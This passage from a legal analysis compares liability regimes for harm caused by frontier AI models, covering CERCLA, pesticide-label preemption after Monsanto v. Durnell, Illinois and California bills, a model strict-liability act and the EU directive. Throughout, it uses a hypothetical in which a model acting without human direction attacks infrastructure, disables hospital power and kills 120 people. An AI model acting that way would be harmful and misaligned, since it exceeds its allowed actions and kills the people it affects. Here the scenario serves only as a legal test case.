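The third-party defence would matter most. CERCLA's contract rule would prevent a developer from blaming customers who had accepted its terms of service, even if they broke those terms. A developer could blame a thief who stole the model, but only if it had guarded against foreseeable theft and the thief's conduct overwhelmed the developer's own contribution. The airlines escaped liability although their own planes did the damage, so a developer whose stolen model caused harm could reasonably draw an analogy to them. The statute should also make clear that the model itself is not a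 third party, so that a developer cannot argue that a model acting without instructions was an outsider.

A permit exemption would be harder to design for AI. A permit for 100 pounds of a chemical specifies how much pollution the regulator has accepted, but a licence to release a model does not normally specify an amount of harm. Exempting any harm from a licensed model would therefore amount to a general compliance defence. A small change of wording could also make the exemption too broad. If it covered harm from any model "subject to" a licence, a developer might qualify even after breaching its licence, just as the steel company was exempt from its reporting duty after breaching its permit.

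The exemption for natural resources suggests a narrower rule. A developer could rely on its licence only if the agency had specifically identified the risk in a public document and accepted it, and the developer had kept to the licence's conditions. Developers would then have more reason than under *Boyle* to look for and report dangerous behaviour. The agency would have to reject vague warnings that a model "may cause harm", or developers would list every risk they could think of.

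Even this narrower rule would be hard to justify for deaths. Claims for natural resources belong to governments and Indian tribes, which hold the resources on behalf of the public or their members. A federal or state government that accepts the loss of a wetland is mostly giving up its own claim, but an agency that accepted a risk of deaths would be giving up claims that belong to the victims' families. If legislators adopt such a rule, it should therefore work like section 107(j) and leave claims under other law intact.

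### The test case

CERCLA does not apply to the test case, because an AI model is not a hazardous substance. If Congress copied section 107 but applied it to harm from frontier models instead of releases of hazardous substances, the developer would be liable. None of the listed causes would help it, because no natural disaster, war or outsider caused the harm. Its safety framework and the agency's evaluation would not change this.

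But a literal copy of the Act would give the relatives of the 120 people who died no claim. The government could recover what it had spent on stopping the model, and owners of damaged property could recover only their own response costs. If Congress allowed claims for deaths and property but kept the $50 million cap, the victims would share a sum equal to about 3% of the property damage alone. They could remove the cap by proving that the main cause was a breach of safety rules that the developer knew about, but in the test case the developer followed its framework.

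CERCLA's harsh treatment of owners who caused no pollution also makes more sense for waste than for deaths. Contaminated land may go on leaking until somebody cleans it up, and the cleanup makes the current owner's property more valuable. A company that bought the developer after the accident would gain nothing comparable from compensating the families. The Superfund itself would still be worth copying, because a public fund could pay the families promptly and then recover the money from the developer. This would protect the families if the developer went bankrupt.

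If the Act included the narrower permit rule, the developer would have to show that the agency had publicly identified the risk of the model attacking infrastructure and had accepted it. An evaluation that only reported test results would not be enough. If the agency had accepted this risk and the Act preserved other claims, the families would have to rely on state law. They would still recover the full amount in the test case, but they would recover nothing in a state that required proof of carelessness.

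A provision like section 120 would make the biggest difference if a federal agency had trained and run the model itself. *Laird* would no longer bar the families' strict liability claims, and the government would owe them what a private developer would owe.

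## Federal approval that displaces state claims: pesticide labels

The Superfund statute preserves state-law claims over registered pesticides. The statute that regulates pesticides also preserves most of them, but it forbids states to add to the federal rules on labels. In June 2026 the U.S. Supreme Court held that this prohibition defeats claims that a weedkiller's label should have warned about cancer.

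### How a pesticide gets its label

Congress passed the Federal Insecticide, Fungicide, and Rodenticide Act (FIFRA) in 1947. At first, the Secretary of Agriculture could not refuse to register a pesticide. Since 1972, the EPA has had to review and register most pesticides before anyone may sell them.

The manufacturer sends the EPA the pesticide's formula, its test results, information about possible harm and a draft label. To register the product, the agency must conclude that it will not generally cause "unreasonable adverse effects" on people or the environment, and that the label complies with FIFRA. A pesticide is "misbranded", and illegal to sell, if its label is false or misleading or leaves out a warning necessary to protect health. Whether a warning is necessary depends partly on the economic and social costs and benefits of using the product, so the agency does not have to demand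 a warning about every conceivable risk.

After registration, the manufacturer must use the approved label, get the EPA's permission for most changes to it, and report new evidence of harm. The EPA reviews each registration every 15 years, and in the meantime it can demand more data, require a new warning or cancel the registration.

Under FIFRA, a state may regulate the sale and use of a registered pesticide, and may even ban it. But 7 U.S.C. § 136v(b) bars states from imposing "any requirements for labeling or packaging" that are "in addition to or different from" the federal ones. The Regulatory Review's *EPA-Approved Pesticide Labels Reign Supreme* (2026) describes this limit as an immediate qualification of the states' general power. Missouri could therefore ban a weedkiller, but could not pass a law requiring a cancer warning on it.

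### When a jury verdict is a "requirement"

A damages verdict does not order anyone to print anything, so it is not obvious that it imposes a requirement. The U.S. Supreme Court addressed this question in *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008). A balloon catheter had burst while a doctor was treating Charles Riegel's heart, and he sued the manufacturer in negligence and strict product liability, among other claims. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had approved the catheter before it went on sale. The medical device statute, in wording very close to FIFRA's, prohibits state requirements about safety or effectiveness that differ from the federal ones.

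Eight of the nine justices held that the claims were barred. Justice Antonin Scalia reasoned that tort liability depends on breach of a legal duty, and that the threat of damages can control a company's behaviour as effectively as a regulation. He also thought juries were badly placed to set safety standards, because they see the patient a device injured but not the patients it helped.

Three years earlier, in *Bates v. Dow Agrosciences* (2005), the Court had limited when federal law displaces state claims. Texas peanut farmers said that Dow's weedkiller had stunted their crops in alkaline soil, although the label recommended it wherever peanuts grow. The lower court had barred most of their claims because a verdict for the farmers would give Dow a strong reason to change its label. Justice John Paul Stevens rejected that test. He wrote that a requirement is "a rule of law that must be obeyed",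 so a verdict that merely induces a company to make an optional change is not one. Courts therefore have to look at what the state's legal duty demands, not at how the company might react to losing.

The farmers could therefore sue over a defective design, a manufacturing fault, careless testing or a broken promise about the product, because none of those duties required Dow to print different words on the label. Claims of fraud and failure to warn concerned the label, but FIFRA would displace them only if the state's standard differed from the federal one. Lawyers call a state claim that enforces the same standard as federal law a parallel claim.

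Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson's dissent in the 2026 case illustrates the distinction with an example. EPA regulations prescribe the word "CAUTION" for a pesticide that moderately irritates the skin. Federal law displaces a state rule that requires the word "WARNING" on the same product, but a state-law claim for damages against a manufacturer that left out "CAUTION" is parallel to the federal requirement and survives.

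### The glyphosate claims

Glyphosate is the weedkilling ingredient in Monsanto's Roundup. The EPA registered it in 1974 without requiring a cancer warning, and concluded in 1991 that it was unlikely to cause cancer in people. In 2015 the International Agency for Research on Cancer, part of the World Health Organization, classified it as a probable carcinogen. The EPA reviewed the evidence again and kept its view, as did regulators in Canada, Australia, Japan and the European Union.

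Tens of thousands of people sued Monsanto, mostly after developing non-Hodgkin's lymphoma, a blood cancer. They argued that the company should have warned them. Monsanto replied that the EPA had approved a label without a cancer warning, so no state could require one.

Most courts rejected this defence. In *Hardeman v. Monsanto* (2021), the Ninth Circuit upheld a California user's award of about $25 million. It held that California's duty to warn paralleled FIFRA's prohibition on misbranded pesticides, and that the EPA's approval of a label did not have the force of law. The Eleventh Circuit ruled against Monsanto on similar grounds in *Carson v. Monsanto* (2024). The Third Circuit disagreed later that year in *Schaffner v. Monsanto*. It reasoned that EPA regulations prevent a manufacturer from changing a label's safety warnings without permission, and concluded that the approved label was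 itself the federal requirement.

The EPA's position was less settled than Monsanto's argument suggested. In 2022 the Ninth Circuit set aside the agency's 2020 interim decision on glyphosate, but the registration and approved label that Monsanto relied on remained in force.

### The Supreme Court's decision

John Durnell had used Roundup for about 20 years when he sued Monsanto in Missouri in 2019. The jury found that Monsanto had failed to warn him that the product could cause lymphoma and awarded him $1.25 million. A Missouri appeal court upheld the award. KCUR's *U.S. Supreme Court backs Monsanto over Missouri man in fight over Roundup* (2026) reports that Monsanto's lawyer, Paul Clement, told the Supreme Court it should not let "a single Missouri jury second-guess" the EPA's judgment.

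In *Monsanto Co. v. Durnell*, the U.S. Supreme Court reversed the award by seven votes to two on 25 June 2026. Both sides accepted that a state-law duty to warn is a labelling requirement. Justice Brett Kavanaugh, writing for the majority, reasoned that federal law also imposed one, because Monsanto had to use its EPA-approved label until the agency approved or demanded another. Durnell's claim would have required a cancer warning that was not on that label, so Kavanaugh concluded that the state requirement was additional to the federal one and that FIFRA displaced it.

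Kavanaugh thought *Riegel* settled the second step, because if the FDA's approval of a device creates federal requirements, the EPA's approval of a label must do so under a nearly identical clause. He distinguished *Bates* because the farmers there had complained about how well the weedkiller worked, which the EPA had not examined when it registered the product. The EPA does examine safety, so its approval reflects a judgment that the label contains every necessary safety warning.

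Jackson, joined by Justice Neil Gorsuch, compared Missouri's duty with a different federal requirement, FIFRA's ban on selling a pesticide whose label lacks a necessary warning. Missouri law prohibits nearly the same thing. In their view, Durnell had a parallel claim, and the jury had simply disagreed with the EPA about whether a cancer warning was necessary.

Jackson's best textual evidence was § 136a(f)(2), under which registration is never a defence to an offence under FIFRA and is only "prima facie evidence" of compliance, which other evidence can rebut. A label could therefore have the agency's approval and still be illegal. Jackson cited a Roundup label that the EPA approved in 1999 without a warning that the container might leak. The EPA then decided that the product could leak or spray onto users who followed the directions, and fined Monsanto for selling a misbranded pesticide.

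Kavanaugh replied that § 136a(f)(2) deals only with offences under FIFRA, not state damages claims. He added that Monsanto was relying on the EPA's specific decision about cancer warnings, not on registration alone. He also relied on the government's assurance that the EPA does not prosecute companies for using the label it told them to use. But the 1999 label is a counterexample, and the majority opinion does not discuss it.

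The justices also disagreed about whether Monsanto could have added a cancer warning without the EPA's prior approval. EPA regulations let manufacturers make "minor modifications" after just notifying the agency. The majority held that these do not include hazard warnings. Jackson thought the rule on hazard warnings covered only immediate dangers such as poisoning, and listed six occasions on which the EPA had let companies, including a subsidiary of Monsanto's owner Bayer, add a state-specific cancer warning without prior approval.

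The majority's reading of the preemption clause is plausible, because a label that a company must use or face penalties looks like a requirement. Its account of *Bates* is also reasonable. The EPA had not reviewed the weedkiller's effectiveness in that case, so the farmers' claims contradicted no agency judgment. That may explain why the *Bates* Court sent their failure-to-warn claims back for further consideration, which Jackson pointed out would have been pointless if any approved label defeated them. Jackson has the stronger argument on § 136a(f)(2). If Congress thought an approved label might still lack a necessary warning, it is hard to see why approval should conclusively prevent a state from enforcing the same duty.

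The decision leaves Durnell without compensation. FIFRA gives injured people no damages claim. The majority suggests that members of the public can petition the EPA for a better label, but that does not help someone who is already ill. Justice White's argument in *Silkwood*, that Congress would not silently remove every remedy, has less force here because Congress wrote the uniformity clause.

### What survives, and what has happened since

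The National Law Review expects claims over defective design, manufacturing faults, negligent testing, fraud and broken warranties to continue, depending on the facts and state law. Those claims fit the categories that *Bates* left open, but if a user calls a design defective only because the label lacks a cancer warning, a court will probably treat the claim as one about the label.

In July, a federal judge in Massachusetts said that *Durnell* did not necessarily end a Roundup user's case (Law360, *Mass. Judge Says Roundup Suit May Survive Justices' Ruling*). In November, a Roundup user told a Massachusetts federal judge that the decision should not defeat his claims because it concerned warnings on labels (Law360, *Roundup User Says Justices' Ruling Doesn't Bar His Claims*). The Supreme Court has also sent a $28 million California award back to the lower courts for reconsideration (Law360,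 *High Court Sends Back $28M Roundup Verdict After Durnell*).

On 30 October, in the first trial after *Durnell*, a Missouri jury unanimously rejected three users' claims against Monsanto for defective design, fraud and negligence, according to The National Law Review's *Monsanto Wins First Roundup® (Glyphosate) Trial*. One verdict is weak evidence about the remaining cases, but it suggests that the surviving claims may be harder to win than failure-to-warn claims. A warning costs a manufacturer little to print, whereas a design claim usually requires the user to show that a safer product was possible.

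On 20 November a Missouri court approved a $7.25 billion nationwide settlement for Roundup users with non-Hodgkin's lymphoma. Payments in the highest tier will average up to $165,000, depending on a person's exposure and age at diagnosis. Bergeson & Campbell's *Court Approves Second Roundup® (Glyphosate) Settlement* (2026) notes that Bayer had earlier agreed to pay between $10.1 billion and $10.9 billion to settle more than 100,000 claims. The two settlements total more than $17 billion, although the EPA had approved the product's label throughout. Until June 2026, that approval gave Monsanto a respectable argument but did not reliably protect it.

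The EPA is also updating its assessment of glyphosate and expects to finish evaluating the cancer risk in late 2026. If it required a warning, a manufacturer that omitted it would break federal law, and users could bring parallel claims. The new requirement would not revive claims about labels the company used while the EPA required them, because the majority objected to punishing a manufacturer for doing what the law then required.

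### State laws that protect approved labels

North Dakota and Georgia passed laws in 2025 that treat an EPA-approved label as a sufficient warning under state law. Durnell's lawyer, Ashley Keller, told the Supreme Court that Congress was also debating legal protection for the company in the farm bill, and argued that juries should decide these cases until Congress acted.

The state laws have much the same effect as *Durnell*. North Dakota has changed its law so that a company with an approved label has done enough to warn users, but its legislature could repeal that protection. After *Durnell*, a state cannot restore the claim. It can still ban the pesticide, but a ban would not compensate anyone who had already used it.

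President Trump has separately signed an executive order to boost domestic glyphosate production. Any protection for companies acting under federal orders would depend on different rules, such as § 707 of the Defense Production Act.

### How preemption differs from a compliance defence

A compliance defence, such as those in the North Dakota and Georgia laws, protects a company because it followed the rules. News reports often describe a decision like *Durnell* as if it did the same.

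Preemption depends instead on a conflict between federal and state law. Monsanto won because Congress had prohibited additional state labelling requirements and the EPA had approved a particular label, which the Court treated as binding. Monsanto did not have to show that it had been careful. If Congress had left states free to demand more, a company could carefully follow federal rules and still lose, as the natural gas company in *McLane* and the fireworks company in *Klein* would have.

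A defendant therefore needs a federal statute that displaces the state's rule, and an official decision on the point in dispute. How specific that decision must be is uncertain. Kavanaugh emphasised that the EPA had repeatedly considered cancer, but he also reasoned that approving a label implies a judgment that it contains every necessary safety warning. On the narrower reading, a user could still sue over a danger the agency had never examined, but on the broader reading approval would bar that claim too. *Bates* supports the user only where the EPA has chosen not to review the subject at all.

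The difference also explains why *Durnell* would not have helped the helicopter company that sprayed pesticide onto the Langans' organic vegetables. The Langans wanted payment for damage from an abnormally dangerous activity. They did not criticise the label, and the company could have paid them without changing it, so their claim would survive both the uniformity clause and *Bates*.

Justice Clarence Thomas, who joined the majority, questioned whether agencies should be able to displace state law at all. The Constitution makes federal "Laws" supreme, and he doubted that an agency's decision is a law in that sense, since Congress did not pass it. No other justice joined his opinion, but a legislature that wants dependable preemption would be wise to state the rule in the statute and leave as little as possible to the agency.

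### Conflict without a preemption clause

Federal law can also displace a state claim by implication, even if no statutory clause covers the claim. There must be an actual conflict between the two, and the U.S. Supreme Court's cases on cars and medicines show that the outcome depends heavily on what the agency was trying to do.

In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), the plaintiff had hit a tree in a 1987 Honda Accord that had no airbag. The Department of Transportation had deliberately let manufacturers choose among airbags and other automatic restraints and phased them in, partly because it wanted a mixture of devices on the road. The Supreme Court held, by five votes to four, that a state-law duty to install airbags would have obstructed that plan. It did so even though the statute contained a savings clause preserving common-law liability for companies that complied with federal standards.

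The Court reached a different result in *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009). Diana Levine, a musician, lost part of her arm to gangrene after a clinician injected an anti-nausea drug into her vein by a risky method. The FDA had approved the drug's label, but a jury found that it should have warned more strongly against that method. The Court treated the approved label as a minimum and upheld the award by six votes to three, because FDA rules allowed the manufacturer to strengthen a warning before the agency approved the change, and there was no clear evidence that the agency would have refused.

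Levine and Durnell both complained about labels that a federal agency had approved. In Levine's case, though, Congress had written no preemption clause for claims about prescription drugs, and the drug company could change its warning on its own. The Court in *Durnell* did not decide whether there was also an implied conflict, because the uniformity clause was enough to resolve the case.

### What this means for AI models

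A federal evaluation of an AI model is not an approval in this sense. If an agency tests the model and reports its findings, but the developer may release or change the model whatever the report concludes, there is no federal requirement for a state's rule to contradict. The report may be useful evidence of care, but under the reasoning in *Durnell* it does not displace state claims, whatever the agency is called and however many tests it runs.

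If Congress went further and copied FIFRA, an agency would have to approve the written warnings that accompany each frontier model, developers would have to use the approved text, and states could not require different warnings. A hospital that sued the developer for not disclosing a known danger would be in Durnell's position. But a hospital that sued over the model's training or safeguards would not be asking for different warnings, so its claim would survive under *Bates*.

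Congress could instead copy the statute on medical devices and prohibit any additional state requirement about a model's safety. Some AI bills contain preemption clauses, and their reach depends heavily on such wording. A device-style clause would defeat claims that a developer should have trained the model differently, if the agency had approved the model and required the developer to keep to the approved form. *Riegel* applied the device clause to strict product liability as well as negligence.

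Whether such a clause would displace strict liability for an abnormally dangerous activity is less clear. A finding that a product was defective implies that the manufacturer should have made or described it differently. Strict liability for an abnormally dangerous activity requires the developer to compensate for harm, without implying that it should have acted differently or requiring it to change the design, improve the label or sell less. If the developer later changes its behaviour, that is the kind of optional response that *Bates* treated as irrelevant.

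The developer would reply by citing *Riegel*, where Scalia emphasised that damages influence conduct. Strict liability also discourages dangerous activities, so the developer could call it a penalty for releasing a model that the agency had approved. This argument is respectable, but it comes close to the test that *Bates* rejected. It also has no obvious limit, since a state tax on AI models would influence developers too. A court should probably let the claim proceed unless the statute displaces "liability" or "damages" as well as "requirements", because Congress knows how to use those words when it wants to give complete protection.

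Mandatory approval would also have a practical drawback. Monsanto's argument depended on its inability to change the warning without permission, and the device manufacturers face similar restrictions. AI developers often alter their models and safeguards after release, sometimes to fix a newly discovered dangerous weakness. If the law froze each model in its approved form, developers would have a better preemption argument but would be slower to repair the model. Letting them strengthen safeguards at once, as drug companies can strengthen warnings, would be safer, but their preemption argument would then be weaker, like the manufacturer's in *Wyeth*.

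### The test case

The developer in the test case cannot rely on preemption because the agency evaluated its model but did not approve it, and no federal statute displaces the families' claims. The developer therefore still owes the full amount.

The result would be the same if a FIFRA-style statute covered the model's written warnings. The families claim payment because an abnormally dangerous activity killed 120 people. They do not argue that a better warning would have saved anyone, and nobody could have avoided the accident by reading one.

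A statute modelled on the one for medical devices would seriously threaten the claim. The developer would argue that the agency had approved the model, that Congress had prohibited further state safety requirements, and that liability of more than $1.5 billion amounts to such a requirement. The families would answer that they accept the approved design and dispute only who should bear the loss, the distinction Justice Linde drew when he held Kenneth Roth liable for his escaped fire. *Bates* supports them, but no Supreme Court decision has applied it to abnormally dangerous activities under a clause as broad as the one in *Riegel*.

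The developer could also argue implied preemption. Suppose the agency had deliberately let developers use different safeguards to learn which worked best. Under *Geier*, a jury could not hold this developer negligent merely for not using a particular one. Strict liability would not interfere with the experiment in the same way, because it does not favour any safeguard over another. It would make the experiment more expensive for the developer whose choice failed, and the agency would have to show that it meant victims to bear that cost.

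## State, model and European rules on compliance by AI developers

No American agency approves frontier AI models the way the EPA approves pesticide labels. State legislators who want to protect careful developers from damages claims have therefore had to decide what else should qualify a developer for protection, who should check that it qualifies, and what should cause it to lose that protection.

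### Immunity for a published safety plan

In February 2026 Senator Bill Cunningham introduced SB 3444, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (Illinois General Assembly, 2026), which would have protected frontier developers from nearly every claim over the worst accidents.

Section 5 defines a "critical harm" as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion of property damage, that a frontier model causes or materially enables. The harm must also involve either a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or a model acting without meaningful human intervention in a way that would be a crime if a person did it. A frontier model is one trained using more than 10^26 operations or more than $100 million of computing.

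Under section 10, a developer "shall not be held liable" for a critical harm that it did not cause intentionally or recklessly, provided it published a safety protocol, followed that protocol before release, and published a transparency report when it released the model. The bill does not mention negligence or strict liability, but its wording is broad enough to cover both.

These conditions are easy to meet. The protocol must summarise the developer's tests, danger thresholds, security and plans for responding to problems, but the bill sets no minimum standard for any of them. No outsider has to confirm that the developer followed the protocol. The condition also does not apply after release, so a developer that later abandoned the monitoring it had promised would lose its protection only if it had been reckless.

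A developer need not publish anything for a new model if it does not reasonably foresee that the model will differ materially from one it has already evaluated. Because the exception depends on what the developer could foresee, it could cover a model that turned out to be far more dangerous than its predecessor.

Section 10 also deems a developer with a similar protocol to have complied if it makes one of two agreements. It can agree to follow the European Union's safety and security rules for AI models, which Article 56 of the EU's AI Act leaves to codes of practice. Or it can agree to let a federal agency study and evaluate its models and publish information about those already released. The bill does not require the developer to fix problems the agency finds or to keep its promise to follow the EU rules.

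On a literal reading, deemed compliance might even excuse reckless harm, because the condition about recklessness is in the same subsection as the publication requirements. A court would probably apply deemed compliance only to the publication requirements, since nothing else in the bill suggests that legislators meant to protect deliberate or reckless conduct. The European option is also odd because signing the code does not protect a developer from damages claims in Europe, so the same promise would have given more protection in Illinois.

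Section 25 treats a developer as complying with the Illinois Act if it complies with another state's substantially similar framework. It also ends the whole Act once the federal government adopts "overlapping requirements" for frontier developers. A modest federal reporting rule could therefore end developers' immunity, and the bill does not address accidents that happened before then.

The shield covers critical harms but not smaller accidents. If a model killed 90 people, seriously injured nobody else and caused $900 million of damage, the victims could sue as usual. If it killed 100 people, they would have no claim unless they could show recklessness or intent. Legislators may reasonably worry about liability that could bankrupt an industry, as Congress did when it passed the Price-Anderson Act. But that Act also required insurance and provided government money for victims, and SB 3444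 did neither.

### What Illinois enacted instead

OpenAI supported SB 3444, arguing that it would reduce serious risks while still letting people and businesses use AI (Munis 2026, *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic’s latest battleground*). Anthropic opposed the bill as a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability". That slightly overstates the bill's effect, since it did not protect reckless developers or cover smaller accidents.

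The law professor Anat Lior told Munis that fault usually does not matter when a company engages in a highly dangerous activity, and that proving intent would be very hard. Recklessness might be easier to prove. If a developer released a model after internal tests had shown it attacking infrastructure, the results would be strong evidence of recklessness. A developer that had tested less would leave less evidence. The *Boyle* rule about warning the government of known dangers has the same weakness.

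In practice, SB 3444 would probably have affected negligence claims most. Courts applying Illinois law have been reluctant to treat new activities as abnormally dangerous, as in the Chicago tank-car case and the 1998 fireworks case, so victims would have lost the claim they were most likely to win.

By July 2026 both companies publicly supported a different bill, SB 315, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026). Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July. He warned against letting a few companies "push the costs and detriment onto ordinary people", according to the Daily Herald.

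Illinois's SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, requires frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish a safety framework and comply with it. From 2028 they must also hire an independent auditor every year. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee may not depend on the audit's findings. The Attorney General can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

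A developer that meets all these requirements gets no protection from damages claims. Section 30 provides that the Act's duties do not limit any rights or remedies under existing law. Section 25 gives victims no new claim for breach of the Act, so they must rely on ordinary tort law. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes a "safe-harbor provision" for developers that follow an equivalent federal standard. The term could mislead, because following that standard satisfies only the Illinois Act and does not affect claims for compensation.

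### Certification in California

Unlike SB 3444, the March 2025 version of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 813* (2025) would require someone to check the developer's work. The state's Attorney General would designate private bodies to certify AI models and applications. Certification at the time of an injury would be a defence to claims for personal injury or property damage, except in cases of intentional misconduct.

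This defence applied to injuries of any severity, and a reckless defendant could use it. It also protected companies that used a certified product. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) gives the example of a company that buys certified self-driving software, notices serious safety problems, and puts the cars on the road anyway. If one of the cars killed a pedestrian, the family could not sue the company or the developer. The Attorney General could withdraw the certifier's authority, but that would not compensate the family.

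The committee's analysis also warned that certifiers competing for customers would have a reason to lower their standards. The bill's sponsor, Fathom, hoped to become a certifier. Supporters, who included AI experts from universities and civil society, argued that independent specialists could adapt standards to a changing technology better than a traditional agency could.

That is a good argument for certification, but it does not explain why a certificate should defeat a claim. The Consumer Attorneys of California pointed out that a company could already cite good standards as evidence that it had taken reasonable care. If the standards were poor, there was no reason for victims to lose their claims.

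The author of SB 813, Jerry McNerney, agreed to replace the defence with a rebuttable presumption that a certified developer had taken due care. The California Senate Committee on Appropriations' *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) describes the amended version of 1 May 2025. The original defence would have defeated a strict liability claim for an abnormally dangerous activity, but the presumption would not affect one, because the victims do not have to prove carelessness.

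By the summer of 2026 the bill no longer contained even the presumption, and Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in that form on 9 September. The text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) sets up a voluntary system in which a state agency designates independent verification organisations, private bodies with expertise in assessing AI risks. The agency has until 2028 to publish its criteria. In a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, an audit of the system to a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action".

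This is close to the traditional American rule on compliance in negligence and product liability. But the provision also covers other claims, so a developer could cite an audit in a strict liability case. The audit would not excuse the developer, but it might help show that the activity was not abnormally dangerous or that punitive damages were inappropriate. Victims could also cite the audit if it had found problems.

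In 2024 the American Law Institute began a project on civil liability for AI, led by Mark Geistfeld. Courts are likely to keep following the Restatements on compliance until they adopt something new from the project.

### A model bill that declares frontier AI abnormally dangerous

In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, published a model bill for states to adopt, the *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act*, or ARCH Act. Section 5 declares the development, training and release of a frontier model by a frontier developer "an abnormally dangerous activity within the meaning of the common law". It makes the developer strictly liable for all catastrophic harm the model causes. Catastrophic harm includes 100 deaths, substantial injuries to 500 people, more than $1 billion of property damage, or significant disruption of critical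 infrastructure.

Victims would avoid the obstacles that Ramakrishnan identifies because they would not have to persuade a court to classify the activity. In *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), the Institute argues that victims cannot prove carelessness when the evidence about training and safety decisions is inside the developer's laboratory.

The ARCH Act creates no defence for compliance, public duty or government contracting, but it does not expressly abolish such defences. Section 4 rules out only arguments that the model acted autonomously or unexpectedly, or that it had intelligence or intent. Section 8 preserves victims' other claims and remedies but does not mention developers' defences.

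The gap in the ARCH Act is small for regulatory compliance, which is no defence to strict liability at common law anyway. But the Future of Life Institute's companion bill on defective products, the *Frontier AI Product Liability Act*, provides that complying with regulations "does not by itself defeat liability". If a state enacted both bills, a developer could argue that legislators had deliberately left this sentence out of the ARCH Act. The argument is weak, but adding one sentence to the ARCH Act would prevent it.

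The bill's omission of public duty is more serious. A developer acting under a legal duty could argue that a statute that adopts the common-law category also adopts its public-duty exception. Victims would reply that section 5 imposes liability for "all" catastrophic harm, and that the exception would defeat the bill's purpose of guaranteeing them a remedy. The victims' reading seems better, but a court in a state that had adopted the exception could reasonably disagree.

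Another drafting problem could encourage such arguments. Section 7 lets people sue over harm "from a violation of §5", but section 5 does not prohibit anything. A developer that had obeyed every law might argue that it had violated nothing. A court should reject that argument, because otherwise nobody could bring the strict liability claim that section 5 creates.

The drafters could solve most of these problems by copying the Superfund statute's phrase "subject only to" and listing the defences they want to allow. However, a state cannot remove federal defences, so a developer could still rely on *Boyle*, on section 707 of the Defense Production Act, or on a federal statute that displaced the claim.

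### The European rule on legal requirements

The European Union addresses compliance by AI developers through product liability law. Its new directive covers products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026 (European Parliament, *Liability for defective products*, 2024). Developers of software, including AI systems, count as manufacturers (DataGuidance, 2024). An injured person must prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that anyone was careless.

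Courts consider product safety requirements, among other factors, when deciding whether a product is defective. The Commission's 2022 proposal, reproduced in EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2022)495*, took this approach, and Article 7 of the final directive keeps it. Under Article 10, a court presumes that a product was defective if it broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of damage the claimant suffered. Complying with the rule creates no presumption that the product was not defective.

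Article 11 comes closest to a compliance defence. A manufacturer is not liable if it proves that the defect "is due to compliance of the product with legal requirements". The legal requirements must have caused the defect, so showing that the product complied with them is not enough. The railways in *Ryan v Victoria* lost on similar reasoning, because the regulations allowed a narrower, safer gap beside the rail than the one they had left.

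For example, suppose a law required AI models in hospitals to carry out certain emergency commands without human approval, and a model shut down a hospital's power because of that feature. The developer could rely on Article 11, because it could not lawfully have removed the feature. If the law only required the developer to assess the risk and take suitable precautions, the developer would have chosen those precautions itself. The European AI Act's duties on the most powerful models are mostly of this second kind, so complying with them will rarely be a defence.

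Article 11 also excuses a manufacturer if scientific and technical knowledge was not advanced enough for anyone to discover the defect. This defence may be more useful to AI developers than the rule about legal requirements. But it depends on what anyone could have discovered, so a developer cannot establish it just by showing that its own tests, or a regulator's, found nothing.

Recital 9 of the European Union's *Directive 2024/2853* (2024) also preserves claims under national law that do not depend on a defect, such as strict liability for damage caused by genetically engineered organisms. A member state could probably pass a law like the ARCH Act on the same basis.

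### The test case

The table assumes that each law is in force where the accident happens. For SB 3444, it also assumes that the developer published the required transparency report or qualified through its agreement with the federal agency.

| | Families of the 120 dead | $1.5 billion of property damage | If a law also required the developer to keep the model running |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 3444 | Nothing | Nothing | No change |
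| ARCH Act | Full compensation | Full compensation | Uncertain, because the bill does not mention the public-duty exception |
| EU directive | Probably compensation | Compensation for private individuals' property only | Probably no change |

Under SB 3444, the accident is a critical harm because the model killed more than 100 people without human direction, in a way that would be a crime if a person did it. Because the families cannot prove carelessness, let alone recklessness, the developer would owe nothing, even though the court treats its activity as abnormally dangerous. Under SB 315, the law Illinois actually passed, the developer would owe the full amount.

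Under the ARCH Act, the court would not need to decide whether the activity was abnormally dangerous. The safety framework and the agency's evaluation would make no difference. If the United States had trained and run the model, the families could not use the Act, because a state cannot waive federal immunity.

Under the European directive, the families should be able to establish a defect, because people are entitled to expect that a model will not disable a hospital. Article 10 also lets a court presume a defect when a product causes damage through an obvious malfunction. The developer could not use the defence for defects caused by complying with legal requirements, because no law required the model to attack the power system. The developer might argue that nobody could have discovered the danger before the accident. The agency's clean evaluation would support that argument but not prove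 it.

The families could receive compensation for the deaths under the directive, but the hospitals and power companies could not recover their losses, because it compensates only natural persons and excludes property used exclusively for professional purposes. The directive would probably not cover most of the $1.5 billion, and the companies would have to rely on their contracts or on national law.

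A legal duty to keep supplying the hospitals would not help the developer much in Europe, because it would explain why the model was still running but not why it was defective.

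## Federal AI bills: displacing state law and protecting evaluators

Congress can displace any of these state AI laws, and the Trump administration has asked it to displace many of them. The leading House bill would displace fewer and leave developers open to damages claims, but it would give almost complete immunity to the private bodies that evaluate the largest developers.

### The executive order and the White House framework

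On 11 December 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14365. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that the order told the attorney general to form a task force whose "sole responsibility" is to challenge state AI laws, and that it made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. The privacy group EPIC objected that a president has no power to eliminate state laws. The order did not itself remove anyone's right to sue. The task force still has to persuade a court that a state law is invalid, for example because it conflicts with a federal statute.

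The White House followed on 20 March 2026 with a legislative framework that asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". It asked Congress to stop states from penalising AI developers for a third party's unlawful conduct involving their models. It also proposed that states should not regulate AI development but remain free to enforce generally applicable laws, such as those against fraud.

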